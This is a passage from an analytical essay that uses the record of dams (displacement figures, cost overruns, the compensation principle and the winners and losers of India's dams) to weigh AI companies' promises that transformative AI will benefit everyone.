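# What Development-Induced Displacement Teaches About the Promised Benefits of Transformative AI

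## Two promises that everyone will gain

Development-induced displacement is the forced loss of home, land or livelihood to make way for a project such as a dam, a mine, a road or a city scheme. Governments usually justify it by a gain for the nation. In 1948 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, spoke to people who were losing their land to the Hirakud Dam, a large irrigation and power project in the eastern state of Orissa. He told them that if they were to suffer, they should suffer "in the interest of the country". *Dams* (Duflo and Pande, 2005), a study of who gained and who lost from India's dams, opens with this quotation.

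The companies that build artificial intelligence now make a similarly broad promise. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), "We believe this transformation should belong to everyone." They mean what economists and AI researchers call transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They compare it to electricity, and their essay begins in a rural American town in the 1920s, before the power lines arrived.

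Dams that supplied some of America's electricity also displaced people. The Grand Coulee project in the north-western United States displaced between 5,100 and 6,350 people, according to Stanley's *Development-induced displacement and resettlement*, and harmed Indigenous communities across the Canadian border who received no compensation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that brought power to much of the rural South, took more care. Koenig's *Toward local development and mitigating impoverishment in development-induced displacement and resettlement* (2002) describes how it sent agricultural advisers to help displaced families find and value new farms.

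Nehru conceded in his appeal that some people would lose, but Altman and Pachocki's sentence in the OpenAI essay mentions no losers, which makes it a larger promise and easier to break.

### Who counts as displaced, and how many

Most writing on the subject counts only people who lose their homes. The World Commission on Dams, an international panel that included both dam builders and opponents, added livelihood displacement, in which people may keep their houses but lose the fields, grazing or fishing they live on. The anthropologist Thayer Scudder, one of the commissioners, would also include the communities that have to take in displaced people. Even these wider definitions cover only physical projects. Stanley points out that the field leaves out policies that shift jobs from one region to another, although these also force people to move. The definitions would also exclude much of the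 loss that people fear from AI.

The commission estimated that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people by 2000, a figure Duflo and Pande cite. The underlying data are just as uncertain. From a sample of 140 large Indian dams, the commission calculated that the average dam displaced 31,340 people, while a World Bank review in the mid-1990s found an average of 13,000 for a new large dam. India has more than 4,000 large dams, so the commission's average would imply some 125 million displaced people in India alone, about three times the upper end of the usual Indian estimates, which is roughly 40 million. The sample almost certainly included too many of the bigger dams to be representative.

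Most writers use a figure of 10 million people displaced each year by projects of all kinds. It comes from the World Bank's environment department, which attributed about 40 per cent of the total to dams and most of the rest to urban development and transport. Later writers prefer 15 million. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC 2016) called that a conservative estimate and compared it with 8.6 million people displaced by conflict and violence. (15 million is about 1.7 times 8.6 million, not more than double, as the centre stated.) The Decolonial Centre's *Development Displacement* (2024) gives Christopher McDowell's estimate of 280 to 300 million people over 20 years, or 14 to 15 million a year.

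These figures are closer to one repeated estimate than to the findings of several independent studies. McDowell built on the work of Michael Cernea, a sociologist who also helped write the World Bank's rules on resettlement. D+C, a magazine on development policy, reports that the 15 million figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Cernea. Koenig credits him with the 10 million figure as well.

Nobody is responsible for keeping a proper count of people displaced by development projects. IDMC, which publishes the standard figures on people displaced inside their own countries, acknowledged in *Off the GRID* (2016) that its global totals leave out those displaced by development. National totals also vary widely. For roughly the same half-century, Migration Information Source gives 25 million displaced people in India and Forced Migration Review gives more than 60 million.

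Most of the known errors are undercounts. Before Brazil built the Tucuruí Dam, planners expected it to displace 1,750 families; the first phase displaced between 25,000 and 35,000 people. Egypt's Aswan High Dam flooded the summer resources of several thousand nomads, and the resettlement and compensation schemes omitted them. Ten million a year is therefore probably too low, and the evidence supports it only as an order of magnitude. A small total can still be a heavy burden for one country. Ghana's Akosombo Dam displaced 80,000 people, about one in every hundred Ghanaians.

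### What the AI companies have promised

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI is the industry's term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) went through the mission statements that OpenAI had filed with the US tax authority over the years. He found that in 2024 the company cut the statement from several sentences to one and widened "humanity" to "all of humanity".

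Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording is easier than "all of humanity" to reconcile with an outcome that benefits humanity as a whole but leaves a great many people worse off.

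The chief executives' essays go further than the missions but also contain more hedges. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote, "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." In the same essay, he made the weaker forecast that "most people" could live more meaningful lives than most can today, and warned that the good outcome "is not guaranteed". In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates, which is less than promising everyone a share.

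Over two years, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved from describing the gains from AI to worrying about how people will divide them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he hoped for "some positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off". Even then, he was less confident that AI could reduce inequality than that it could invent new technology, and thought it would be a "terrible moral failure" if rich countries gained while poor ones gained little. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he suggested that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, and repeated an earlier warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he feared that economies could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where the main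 problem would be finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits.

OpenAI's fullest statement is a policy paper of April 2026. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a set of early ideas for "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone". Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, quotes long passages in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. In them, OpenAI promises "a higher quality of life for all" and says that if AI ends up benefiting only a few while most people lack access to the opportunities it creates, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise". Companies rarely put such a test of their own failure in writing. But most of the 20 proposals, which include a public wealth fund, need governments to act, because OpenAI can't levy a tax or run a system of unemployment insurance. Its own contribution so far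 is small beside the promise. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August the company awarded 14 outside projects $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

### Three meanings of "benefits everyone"

These statements mix three claims. The weakest is *total gain*, that everyone's gains add up to more than everyone's losses. Nehru's appeal to the interest of the country requires only this. A much stronger claim is *gain for each person*, which is false if even one person loses. Amodei's "everyone is better off" and Altman's "everyone can have an excellent life" both suggest it. The last claim, *fair shares*, is that people divide the gain fairly. A technology could make a warehouse worker slightly richer and the technology's owners richer by billions. Everyone would have gained, but many people would not call the division fair.

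Economists have two standards for judging whether a change is an improvement. A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few real policies meet this standard. In the 1930s, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed an easier one, the compensation principle, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they ever do.

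Suppose a dam leaves farmers downstream better off by 100 and people in the valley worse off by 40. The table shows how each group fares, depending on how much the farmers pay the people in the valley.

| Winners pay losers | Winners end with | Losers end with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −40 | +60 |
| 40 | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| 50 | +50 | +10 | +60 |
| 70 | +30 | +30 | +60 |

If the farmers pay nothing, the dam still passes the compensation principle, because they could have paid 40 and kept 60. It isn't a Pareto improvement, since the valley is 40 worse off. A payment of 40 makes it one, although the valley only breaks even. If the payment is between 40 and 100, both groups gain. The total gain is 60 in every row, so the people in the valley can't tell from the total how much they will be paid.

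The arithmetic also works only if the valley receives the full payment. If officials, lawyers and delays absorb half of the money, the farmers must pay 80 to deliver 40, and they keep only 20. If less than 40 per cent gets through, no payment can fully compensate the valley and leave the farmers better off, even though the farmers gain more than the valley loses.

The compensation principle has a serious defence, because almost any useful change hurts somebody and a government that waited for Pareto improvements would build very little. If a country carries out many projects, the people who lose from one may also gain from the next, so nearly everyone comes out ahead over a lifetime. This second argument works only if losses fall more or less at random, but in India tribal communities in the upland valleys bore far more than their share of the displacement from dams. The principle also counts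 a rupee lost by a family with nothing else as equal to a rupee gained by a prosperous farmer.

Every entry in the table also depends on a baseline. The right baseline is what would have happened to the same people without the project. If a family's income rises by 10 after the move but would have risen by 50 without it, the family is 40 worse off because of the project, even though it is richer than before. The same problem will arise with AI. If growth is as fast as Amodei thinks possible, some people who lose their careers may still be better off than they are today, and companies and workers could honestly disagree about whether AI has benefited those people, depending on the baseline they use.

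Duflo and Pande write that the gains from dams could in principle compensate the people who lose land or livelihood, but that it is unclear whether this happens when the winners hold the political and economic power. In India, they found that poverty fell downstream of the dams and rose in the districts where the dams were built, which suggests that the losers often aren't compensated.

### What the record of dams can and cannot tell us

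Researchers can now compare the forecasts for dams with the results, but they were slow to do so. Kader Asmal, who chaired the World Commission on Dams, observed in the preface to its report, *Dams and Development* (2000), that the world had spent $2 trillion on large dams with hardly any comprehensive, independent analysis of the return. The commission examined about 1,000 of more than 45,000 dams, some more thoroughly than others, and warned that its data were not a "final verdict".

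The record also shows where promises broke. Nehru's government set up an organisation to rehouse the people displaced at Hirakud, planned to have new settlements ready well before the water rose, and by 1962 had paid out more compensation than it had budgeted. Yet only 11 per cent of the displaced people chose to live in the settlements, whose planners seem to have known little about rural life. Koenig writes that, in hindsight, the compensation looks grossly underestimated. Checking only that the government had a plan and spent the money would have missed both problems, so anyone judging a proposal to share the gains from AI also needs to check whether the sum is large enough and whether people can use what they receive.

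None of this proves that AI will repeat what happened at Hirakud. The gains from AI might be far larger relative to the losses than those of any dam, which would make compensation easier to afford. But Amodei argues that workers recovered from earlier technologies because each one replaced only a small part of what people can do, and that AI may replace much more. If he is right, the encouraging precedents, and for some purposes the discouraging ones, are weaker guides to AI than they seem.

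## Did the promised benefits arrive?

Governments and lenders usually approve a dam on the strength of one number, the forecast benefit-cost ratio. Planners estimate the benefits and costs for every year of the dam's life, discount the later ones because money in forty years is worth less than money today, and divide one total by the other:

$$\text{benefit-cost ratio} = \frac{\sum_t B_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t C_t/(1+r)^t}$$

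*B* and *C* are the benefits and costs in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate. A project with a ratio above 1 satisfies the compensation principle. The choice of *r* matters a great deal for dams because they cost money early and earn it late. At 3 per cent a year, $100 earned fifty years from now is worth $23 today, but at 10 per cent it is worth 85 cents.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

People tend to forecast from the details of their own plan and to ignore how similar plans turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. In 1970 the planners of Colombia's Chivor hydroelectric project made no allowance for a change in the exchange rate, because they trusted the government's recent record. The peso then fell steeply against the dollar.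 More than half of the project's costs were for imports, and its real cost rose by 32 per cent.

Promoters may also understate costs on purpose, because a dam that looks cheap is easier to get approved. Ansar and colleagues found that democracies announced over-optimistic building schedules more often than autocracies but took just as long to build, and they suspect that elected politicians promised faster construction than they expected. But comparing forecasts with outcomes can't distinguish dishonesty from sincere optimism, and the researchers admit that the two are hard to separate.

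Economic evaluations of dams typically count only direct costs and benefits and leave out social and environmental effects, according to the World Commission on Dams. Budgets do include resettlement, but only at the amount the builder pays, so underpaying displaced families makes a dam look cheaper. In *Requiem for Rivers*, Du and Zhang (2025) studied 35,140 dams around the world and found that temperatures rise downstream, a burden on people who may have had no part in the project.

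### What 245 dams cost

Ansar and colleagues compared the approved budgets and final costs of 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest on debt. Three dams in four went over budget. The mean overrun was 96 per cent and the median 27 per cent. The mean is so much higher because one dam in ten cost more than three times its budget.

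The typical forecast was $140 of benefits for every $100 of costs, a ratio of 1.4. In the table, those benefits stay fixed while the cost rises.

| Cost overrun | Cost | Benefits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the forecast) | 100 | 140 | 1.40 |
| 27% (median) | 127 | 140 | 1.10 |
| 40% (break-even) | 140 | 140 | 1.00 |
| 96% (mean) | 196 | 140 | 0.71 |
| 200% (one dam in ten did worse) | 300 | 140 | 0.47 |

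Nearly half the dams had cost overruns large enough to wipe out their forecast net benefits. A dam with the median overrun still pays for itself if its benefits match the forecast, but loses money if they fall 10 per cent short.

Someone judging a single dam should probably use the median cost overrun, but a treasury that pays for many dams has to care about the mean, because its budget covers the disasters as well as the successes. In 2010 prices, planners expected the average dam in the sample to cost about $700 million, but it cost about $1.46 billion.

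Eight dams in ten also finished late, by an average of 2.3 years across the whole sample. Ansar and colleagues found no improvement in cost or schedule forecasts over more than seventy years. That is hard to explain by honest error alone, because planners who kept making mistakes in the same direction should eventually have noticed.

Their remedy is reference class forecasting, which bases forecasts on the record of finished projects. Pakistan's planners gave the Diamer-Bhasha Dam a benefit-cost ratio of 1.43. Based on the record of the 245 dams, they would have to double the budget to be 80 per cent sure of staying within it, which would lower the ratio to 0.72.

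### The industry's reply

Dam builders objected at once. The International Hydropower Association, in *Do the benefits of sustainable hydropower outweigh the costs?* (2014), complained that Ansar and colleagues had overlooked the many benefits of dams. In ENR's *Why We Need More Large Dams*, the International Commission on Large Dams, a professional body of dam engineers, called the results deeply flawed, partly because the paper focuses on time and cost and neglects what developing countries need. This criticism is fair because the paper asks whether to build more dams. Ansar and colleagues measured the dams' costs, but for the benefits they relied on planners' forecasts and on others' evidence that benefits also tend to fall short.

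Water Power Magazine's *Oxford study on large dams* makes a weaker complaint, that 245 dams can't represent 50,000. A sample of that size can be adequate if it is representative. The researchers included every large dam for which they could find reliable figures, mostly from development banks and American government agencies, and dams without reliable figures may have done better or worse. Outsiders can't easily check because the researchers did not publish the list of dams, as critics pointed out in ENR's *Critics Counter Oxford Research on Viability of Large Dams*.

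Brian Sadden, who appears to be a hydropower engineer, called the headline average misleading in Good Authority's *More controversy on the economic costs of dams* (2014). He had a point, since few individual dams overran by anything like 96 per cent. Place matters as well. Dams in North America overran by 11 per cent on average and dams elsewhere by 104 per cent. (Weighted by the number of dams, those two figures give about 89 per cent, a little below the published mean.)

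Water Power Magazine also argued that high discount rates are unfair to structures that can run for a century at little cost. High rates do count heavily against dams, but a low rate would also give more weight to lasting losses, such as flooded farmland, which are rarely counted.

The best answer to Ansar and colleagues is *Were the hydro dams financed by the World Bank from 1976 to 2005 worthwhile?* (Awojobi and Jenkins, 2015), which measured benefits as well as costs for 58 dams. Real costs ran 27 per cent over budget, and delays caused a further loss equal to 3.5 per cent of the original cost. The benefits were still worth 1.5 times the costs.

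The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to overcome them. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) tested this idea in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* and found that three-quarters of the projects did better than planners expected and a quarter failed. Projects whose costs and benefits both exceeded the forecast gained $11.3 billion, while those that failed because of their costs lost $2.3 billion.

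These results make it hard to argue that large dams generally lose money. But they cover only hydropower projects that had already passed the World Bank's appraisal, and irrigation dams have done worse.

### Water and power against their targets

For decades, lenders hardly checked whether the promised benefits arrived. The World Bank was probably the largest single financier of dams after the Second World War, but it did not review them as a group until the mid-1990s. River Resource Hub's *A Critique of "The World Bank's Experience With Large Dams"* objected that the review did not compare forecast costs and benefits with actual ones for any of the 50 dams it covered. The World Commission on Dams also found little evidence in the review on economic performance.

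In the commission's own survey, almost half of 52 dams with an irrigation scheme fell short of the planned command area, the land that the canals were meant to reach. Five years after opening, the average scheme watered about 70 per cent of the area promised for that date, and it took some thirty years to catch up. A quarter of the schemes reached less than 35 per cent in their first five years. Governments often failed to pay for the small canals that carry water to the fields, or split responsibility for them between agencies. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a field that gets its water 25 years late yields less than a tenth of the forecast benefit.

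Lenders often judge a project by its economic rate of return, which is the discount rate at which its benefits equal its costs. In developing countries they usually want at least 10 per cent. For 14 irrigation dams that the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank financed, the average return fell from just over 15 per cent in the forecast to 10.5 per cent in the evaluation. Twelve of the 14 were forecast to earn more than 12 per cent, but five did.

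Part of that shortfall came from a fall in the price of rice, partly because irrigation and better seeds had increased the harvest. After inflation, the world price averaged $850 a ton between 1950 and 1981 and $350 after 1985. Planners who valued future crops at the old price overestimated what farmers would earn. People who buy rice gained from the lower price, but a project's accounts don't include that gain. A dam could therefore miss its forecast and still have done a lot of good, mostly for people far away.

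Hydropower did better, with 63 dams producing, on average, close to the electricity planners had promised. But a few strong performers raised that average, and more than half of the dams fell short. About a fifth produced less than three-quarters of their target. Of 20 hydropower projects evaluated by development banks, 11 earned less than forecast and seven earned more.

The Grand Coulee project shows how much a dam's benefits can depend on its purpose. Over fifty years, its power station earned about $15 billion in real terms, against costs of $5.7 billion. The irrigation scheme beside it, the Columbia Basin Project, watered only about half the planned land. Even with generous assumptions about the crops, the commission estimated benefits of $1.32 billion against costs of $1.47 billion, a ratio of 0.9. The irrigation scheme looks affordable only with the power station's profits added, and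 the country could have spent those profits on something else.

Thailand's Pak Mun Dam generated as much electricity as planners had forecast, but it could not supply enough at peak hours in the dry season, when the country most needed it. It therefore replaced a much smaller gas plant than the forecast assumed. It also cost 68 per cent more than planned, and the return dropped from 12.1 to 7.9 per cent.

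Drinking water had the worst record against physical targets. About 70 per cent of 29 dams delivered less than promised over time, and a quarter delivered less than half, partly because planners had overestimated how much water cities would need.

### The Tennessee Valley

Few development projects have better evidence behind them than the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to modernise one of America's poorest regions with cheap electricity, roads and a shipping canal. Between 1934 and 2000 Congress gave it about $20 billion in 2000 prices, most of it between 1940 and 1958. At its peak, the annual subsidy per household equalled about a tenth of a typical household's income.

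*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) estimates how the Tennessee Valley would have done without the Tennessee Valley Authority. In the 1930s Congress considered similar authorities for other regions, but infighting blocked the plan. Kline and Moretti compared counties in the Tennessee Valley with similar counties in those regions, and checked that the two groups had been on similar paths in the twenty years before 1933.

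Farm employment in the valley rose while the subsidies lasted, but the gain then disappeared. Factory employment also rose, and it kept growing faster than in the comparison counties for forty years after the subsidies ended. Because factories paid better than farms, incomes in the valley also rose for a long time. Judged by these results, the programme looked like a great success in 2000.

Some of that success came at the expense of other places. Factories become more productive when they cluster together, because firms can share skilled workers and learn from one another. A factory that moved to Tennessee raised the productivity of the factories around it, but lowered productivity wherever it would otherwise have been. Kline and Moretti found that clustering had the same proportional effect on productivity everywhere, so the gains and losses from moving factories cancelled out across the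 country.

Better power and transport from the Tennessee Valley Authority still raised manufacturing productivity across the United States by 0.3 per cent. Kline and Moretti put the long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion, a ratio of just under 1.4. So the Authority, a celebrated success, did about as well as the typical dam in the sample of 245 was expected to do. Kline and Moretti warn that their result probably depends on conditions at the time.

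*The Power of Hydroelectric Dams* gives a reason to take that warning seriously. It compares places in the United States before and after a dam was built, and with similar places that had none. Where the dam was built before 1950, local population density more than doubled over fifty years. Later dams had only modest effects, probably because high-voltage lines could by then carry cheap electricity to factories elsewhere.

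### China and Brazil

The Three Gorges Dam in China is much larger than any dam in Tennessee, and its estimated benefits depend even more on growth in the surrounding region. Yan, Wang and Huang (2025), in *The Growth Tide*, estimate that it raised output per person by 9.1 per cent in the counties it affected, with nearly all of the gain in those downstream. They estimate a return on the project of minus 65.5 per cent when they count only income from electricity, and 322.3 per cent when they add regional growth from sources such as better shipping and new industrial land.

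The Tennessee result suggests some caution about the larger figure. Yan and colleagues compare affected counties with others. If a factory moved to the Yangtze from one of those other counties, the gap between the two groups includes both the gain in one place and the loss in the other, so it overstates the gain to China as a whole.

Brazil seemed to offer cleaner evidence. *Development Effects of Electrification* (Barham, Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2011) studied the spread of hydropower there between 1960 and 2000. Simply comparing places with and without electricity would mislead, because governments may connect areas that are already booming or especially poor. So the paper used a computer model to simulate a grid based only on geography. For each decade, the model placed as many dams and power lines as Brazil had built, in the locations where water flow and slope made them cheapest. The paper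 then used this simulated grid to isolate the part of the real grid's growth that geography alone could explain.

The estimated gains were large. When a county went from no electricity to full access, its score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.09, or 17 per cent of the average. House values also rose. Few people moved, so the researchers concluded that electricity had made the existing residents more productive.

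That evidence now looks much weaker. The model included some random variation, and Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance (2026) found in *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* that the results changed when they reran it. In most runs the imaginary grid predicted the real one poorly. The data also contained errors. Brazil created about a thousand municipalities in the 1990s, and the original code in effect treated missing figures for some of them as zero. In one southern county this cut the education score from 0.787 to 0.534.

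In the *Supplemental Appendix* to the comment, Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance show how much such errors matter. They ran the model 100 times with better controls for geography. Before they corrected the data, 98 runs showed a statistically significant improvement in human development, but after one version of the corrections, only one did. The corrected estimate was a gain of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, so the data are consistent with no gain, and the original estimate of 0.09 is near the top of the plausible range.

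Electricity surely benefited Brazil. The World Bank's *How Brazil's investment in hydropower infrastructure contributed to its long-term development* describes a simulation in which the country's output falls drastically if its power supply stays at its 1970s level. But that counterfactual is extreme, since Brazil would presumably have built other power stations if it hadn't built big dams. *Rural electrification, the credibility revolution, and the limits of evidence-based policy* (Ankel-Peters and Schmidt, 2025) describes research on rural electrification as divided between studies that find very large effects and studies that find small ones.

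### Forecasts of what AI will add

No lender asks for a benefit-cost ratio for transformative AI as a whole. Investors look at forecasts for particular companies and data centres. Forecasts for the whole economy come mostly from economists, and the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu makes one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the economy and that, within ten years, companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that work by an average of 14.4 per cent, productivity rises by 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

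Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in *AI and Growth* (2024) but drew their inputs from different studies. Their middle estimate was 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much as Acemoglu's, and their range ran from 0.07 to 1.24. They differed from him on how many tasks AI would take on and how much money it would save, both of which depend on how good AI becomes. Acemoglu took his figures from experiments with the models of 2023 and earlier. AI can now do much longer and harder tasks, so his figure of 4.6 per cent of work looks too low.

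Both calculations also treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper. People who expect explosive growth drop that assumption. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered AI that can do nearly everything a human worker does. At present, a company that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than double the output. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the economy can use its extra output to add both machines and workers, and some of the new AI workers can do research that makes all the others more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu thought growth of around 30 per cent a year, ten times today's rate, was plausible, but that no one should be confident of it. Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent is a somewhat more modest version of the same idea.

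The disagreement is largely about bottlenecks. Suppose a new medicine takes one year of analysis and one year of clinical trials. If AI does the analysis instantly, the medicine arrives in one year instead of two. Even a far more intelligent AI could not speed this up further unless somebody also shortened the trials. Forecasters who expect modest growth think much of the economy resembles the trials. Those who expect explosive growth think AI and robots will gradually take over the slow steps as well. Neither side can settle this by looking at how intelligent the models are, because they disagree about how far the slow steps can be sped up.

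As with rice, a forecast that values AI's future work at today's wages may badly overstate what that work will sell for once everyone has it. Consumers could benefit enormously even if AI companies' revenues disappoint investors. If a few companies can keep prices high, they could instead earn large revenues while consumers gain little, so revenue is a poor measure of whether the public has gained.

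### What the measurements show

Studies of individual tasks have generally been encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With it, they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. New and less skilled workers gained most, and the best gained little.

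A gain at one company does not establish a gain across the whole economy, and a successful company may, like the Tennessee Valley, gain partly by taking business from others. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the records, which ran to 2024, ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. Both studies cover weaker AI than people use now, from a time when companies had barely begun to reorganise around it, so they are limited evidence about future gains.

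*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. The programmers predicted that AI would make them 24 per cent faster. It made them 19 per cent slower, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Unlike the promoters of a dam, these programmers had nothing to gain from exaggerating, and they still mistook a slowdown for a speedup in their own work. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them therefore deserve some suspicion.

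National statistics can rule out only the most dramatic claims, such as growth of 10 per cent a year; the American economy grew by about 2 per cent in 2025. But Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, too little to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity. The gain Aghion and Bunel forecast would become visible only after several years, and economists would then argue about how much of it came from AI.

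### Is there a record to check them against?

Someone who doubts the budget for a dam can compare it with 245 others, but there is no similar record for transformative AI. Steam, electricity and computers are the obvious comparisons, but that is a very short list, and few people made numerical forecasts of their total benefit that anyone could now check.

Economists have at least measured the effects of those technologies, and the gains came slowly. Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), found that steam added most to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1870, some eighty years after James Watt's patent, and even then added only about 0.4 percentage points a year. Computers seem to have added more. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, though computers were not the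 only cause, and then fell back.

Compared with these, Aghion and Bunel's forecast looks ordinary and Amodei's looks unprecedented, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's, but not a decisive one. World economic growth has accelerated more than tenfold before, from a small fraction of 1 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution to about 3 per cent in the twentieth century. People who expect explosive growth say that AI could do this again. If AI really can replace almost all human work, it differs from steam and computers in the most important respect, and their record would be a poor guide. However, the earlier acceleration took well over a century, and nobody has shown that a second one would be faster.

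Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains that American factories saw little benefit until the 1920s, because owners at first put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. The large gains came only when they rebuilt the factories. The Tennessee Valley waited even longer. In 1930 it was among the poorest parts of the country and had little electricity. That changed after Congress decided to pay for electrification.

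## Who gained and who lost

In 2005 the World Bank announced $270 million in grants and guarantees for the Nam Theun 2 Dam in Laos. A senior official told the *New York Times* that the Bank would never find a project of this kind that "every single person" thought was good for them. Duflo and Pande quote the remark in the published version of their study of Indian dams (2007) and object that it assumes governments can compensate the losers. A benefit-cost ratio can't show whether governments do so, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Duflo and Pande therefore measured the effects on each side of a dam separately.

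Dams suit this kind of study because geography largely decides who gains and who loses. Farmers downstream, in the command area, get water from the canals. The reservoir covers fields and forest in the catchment area upstream, and seepage can leave the soil around it waterlogged or salty. Officials also often limit how much water upstream farmers may take, especially in dry years, so that the reservoir fills.

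### Why a simple comparison misleads

India had 882 large dams in 1971 and 3,364 in 1999, when 46 per cent of districts still had none. Comparing districts with and without dams could give a misleading estimate of how dams affect poverty, because state governments choose where to build. Gujarat and Maharashtra, two of the richer states, were among the biggest dam builders, and they would probably have reduced poverty faster than other states anyway.

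In their 2005 working paper, Duflo and Pande showed how easily comparisons between states can mislead. States with more dams had more irrigated land and less poverty. When Duflo and Pande added dams that states would finish in the next five years, the relationship hardly changed, even though an unfinished dam can't irrigate a field. This suggests that growth led states to build dams, as well as dams leading to growth. Comparing districts within one state removes some of the problem, but a state may put its dams near its best farmland.

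Duflo and Pande needed an instrument, which is economists' term for something that affects where dams go but has no other effect on how farming and poverty change. They used the slope of rivers. Irrigation water usually flows to the fields by gravity, so a flat river makes a poor site, but if the river is too steep, the water runs fast enough to wear away the canals. Very steep rivers suit hydropower, which some irrigation dams also produce. Districts with river slopes of 1.5 to 3 per cent got more dams than flat ones, districts with slopes of 3 to 6 per cent got fewer, and the number rose again in districts with still steeper rivers.

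A river's slope stays the same from year to year, so it can't explain by itself why the number of dams changes. Duflo and Pande combined it with a prediction of how many dams each state would have:

$$\text{predicted dams in state } s = (\text{all dams in India in year } t) \times (\text{state } s\text{'s share of India's dams in 1970})$$

If a state had a fifth of India's dams in 1970 and India had 3,000 dams in some later year, the formula gives 600, however many the state really built. River slopes then predict how the state would have spread its dams among its districts. With these predictions in place of the government's actual choices, the researchers estimated an equation that, without its control variables, looks like this:

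$$y_{it} = a\,D_{it} + b\,U_{it}$$

Here *y* is an outcome in district *i* in year *t*, such as the poverty rate, *D* is the number of dams in the district, and *U* is the number in neighbouring districts upstream. The coefficient *a* is the effect of a dam on its own district, and *b* is its effect on the next district downstream. The controls remove the effects of permanent district characteristics, statewide changes in a given year, and nationwide changes linked to the slope of rivers.

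The method assumes that, without dams, the gap between districts with gentle rivers and districts with flat ones would have changed in the same way in states that built many dams as in states that built few. Nobody can fully test this assumption. The estimates also apply to dams built where the geography was favourable. Dams that politicians put in worse places may have done less good, and Duflo and Pande think their results may be close to a best case.

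The farming data are yearly and cover 271 districts from 1971 to 1999, although the figures for irrigated area stop in 1987. The poverty data come from household surveys covering 374 districts in 1973, 1983, 1987, 1993 and 1999. An average district had about 1.5 million people. Most dams had no maps of their catchment and command areas, so the study compared whole districts. A dam's own district usually contains most of its catchment area and some of its command area, while the next district downstream contains only command area.

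### The two sides of an Indian dam

The table gives the published estimates, with standard errors in brackets. As a rough rule, an estimate less than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Effect of one more dam | Next district downstream | Dam's own district |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigated area, hectares | +497 (223) | +2,321 (2,358) |
| Farm production, per cent | +0.34 (0.12) | +0.09 (0.70) |
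| Poverty rate, percentage points | −0.15 (0.07) | +0.77 (0.32) |
| Poverty rate, with an extra control for trends | −0.19 (0.08) | +0.26 (0.77) |

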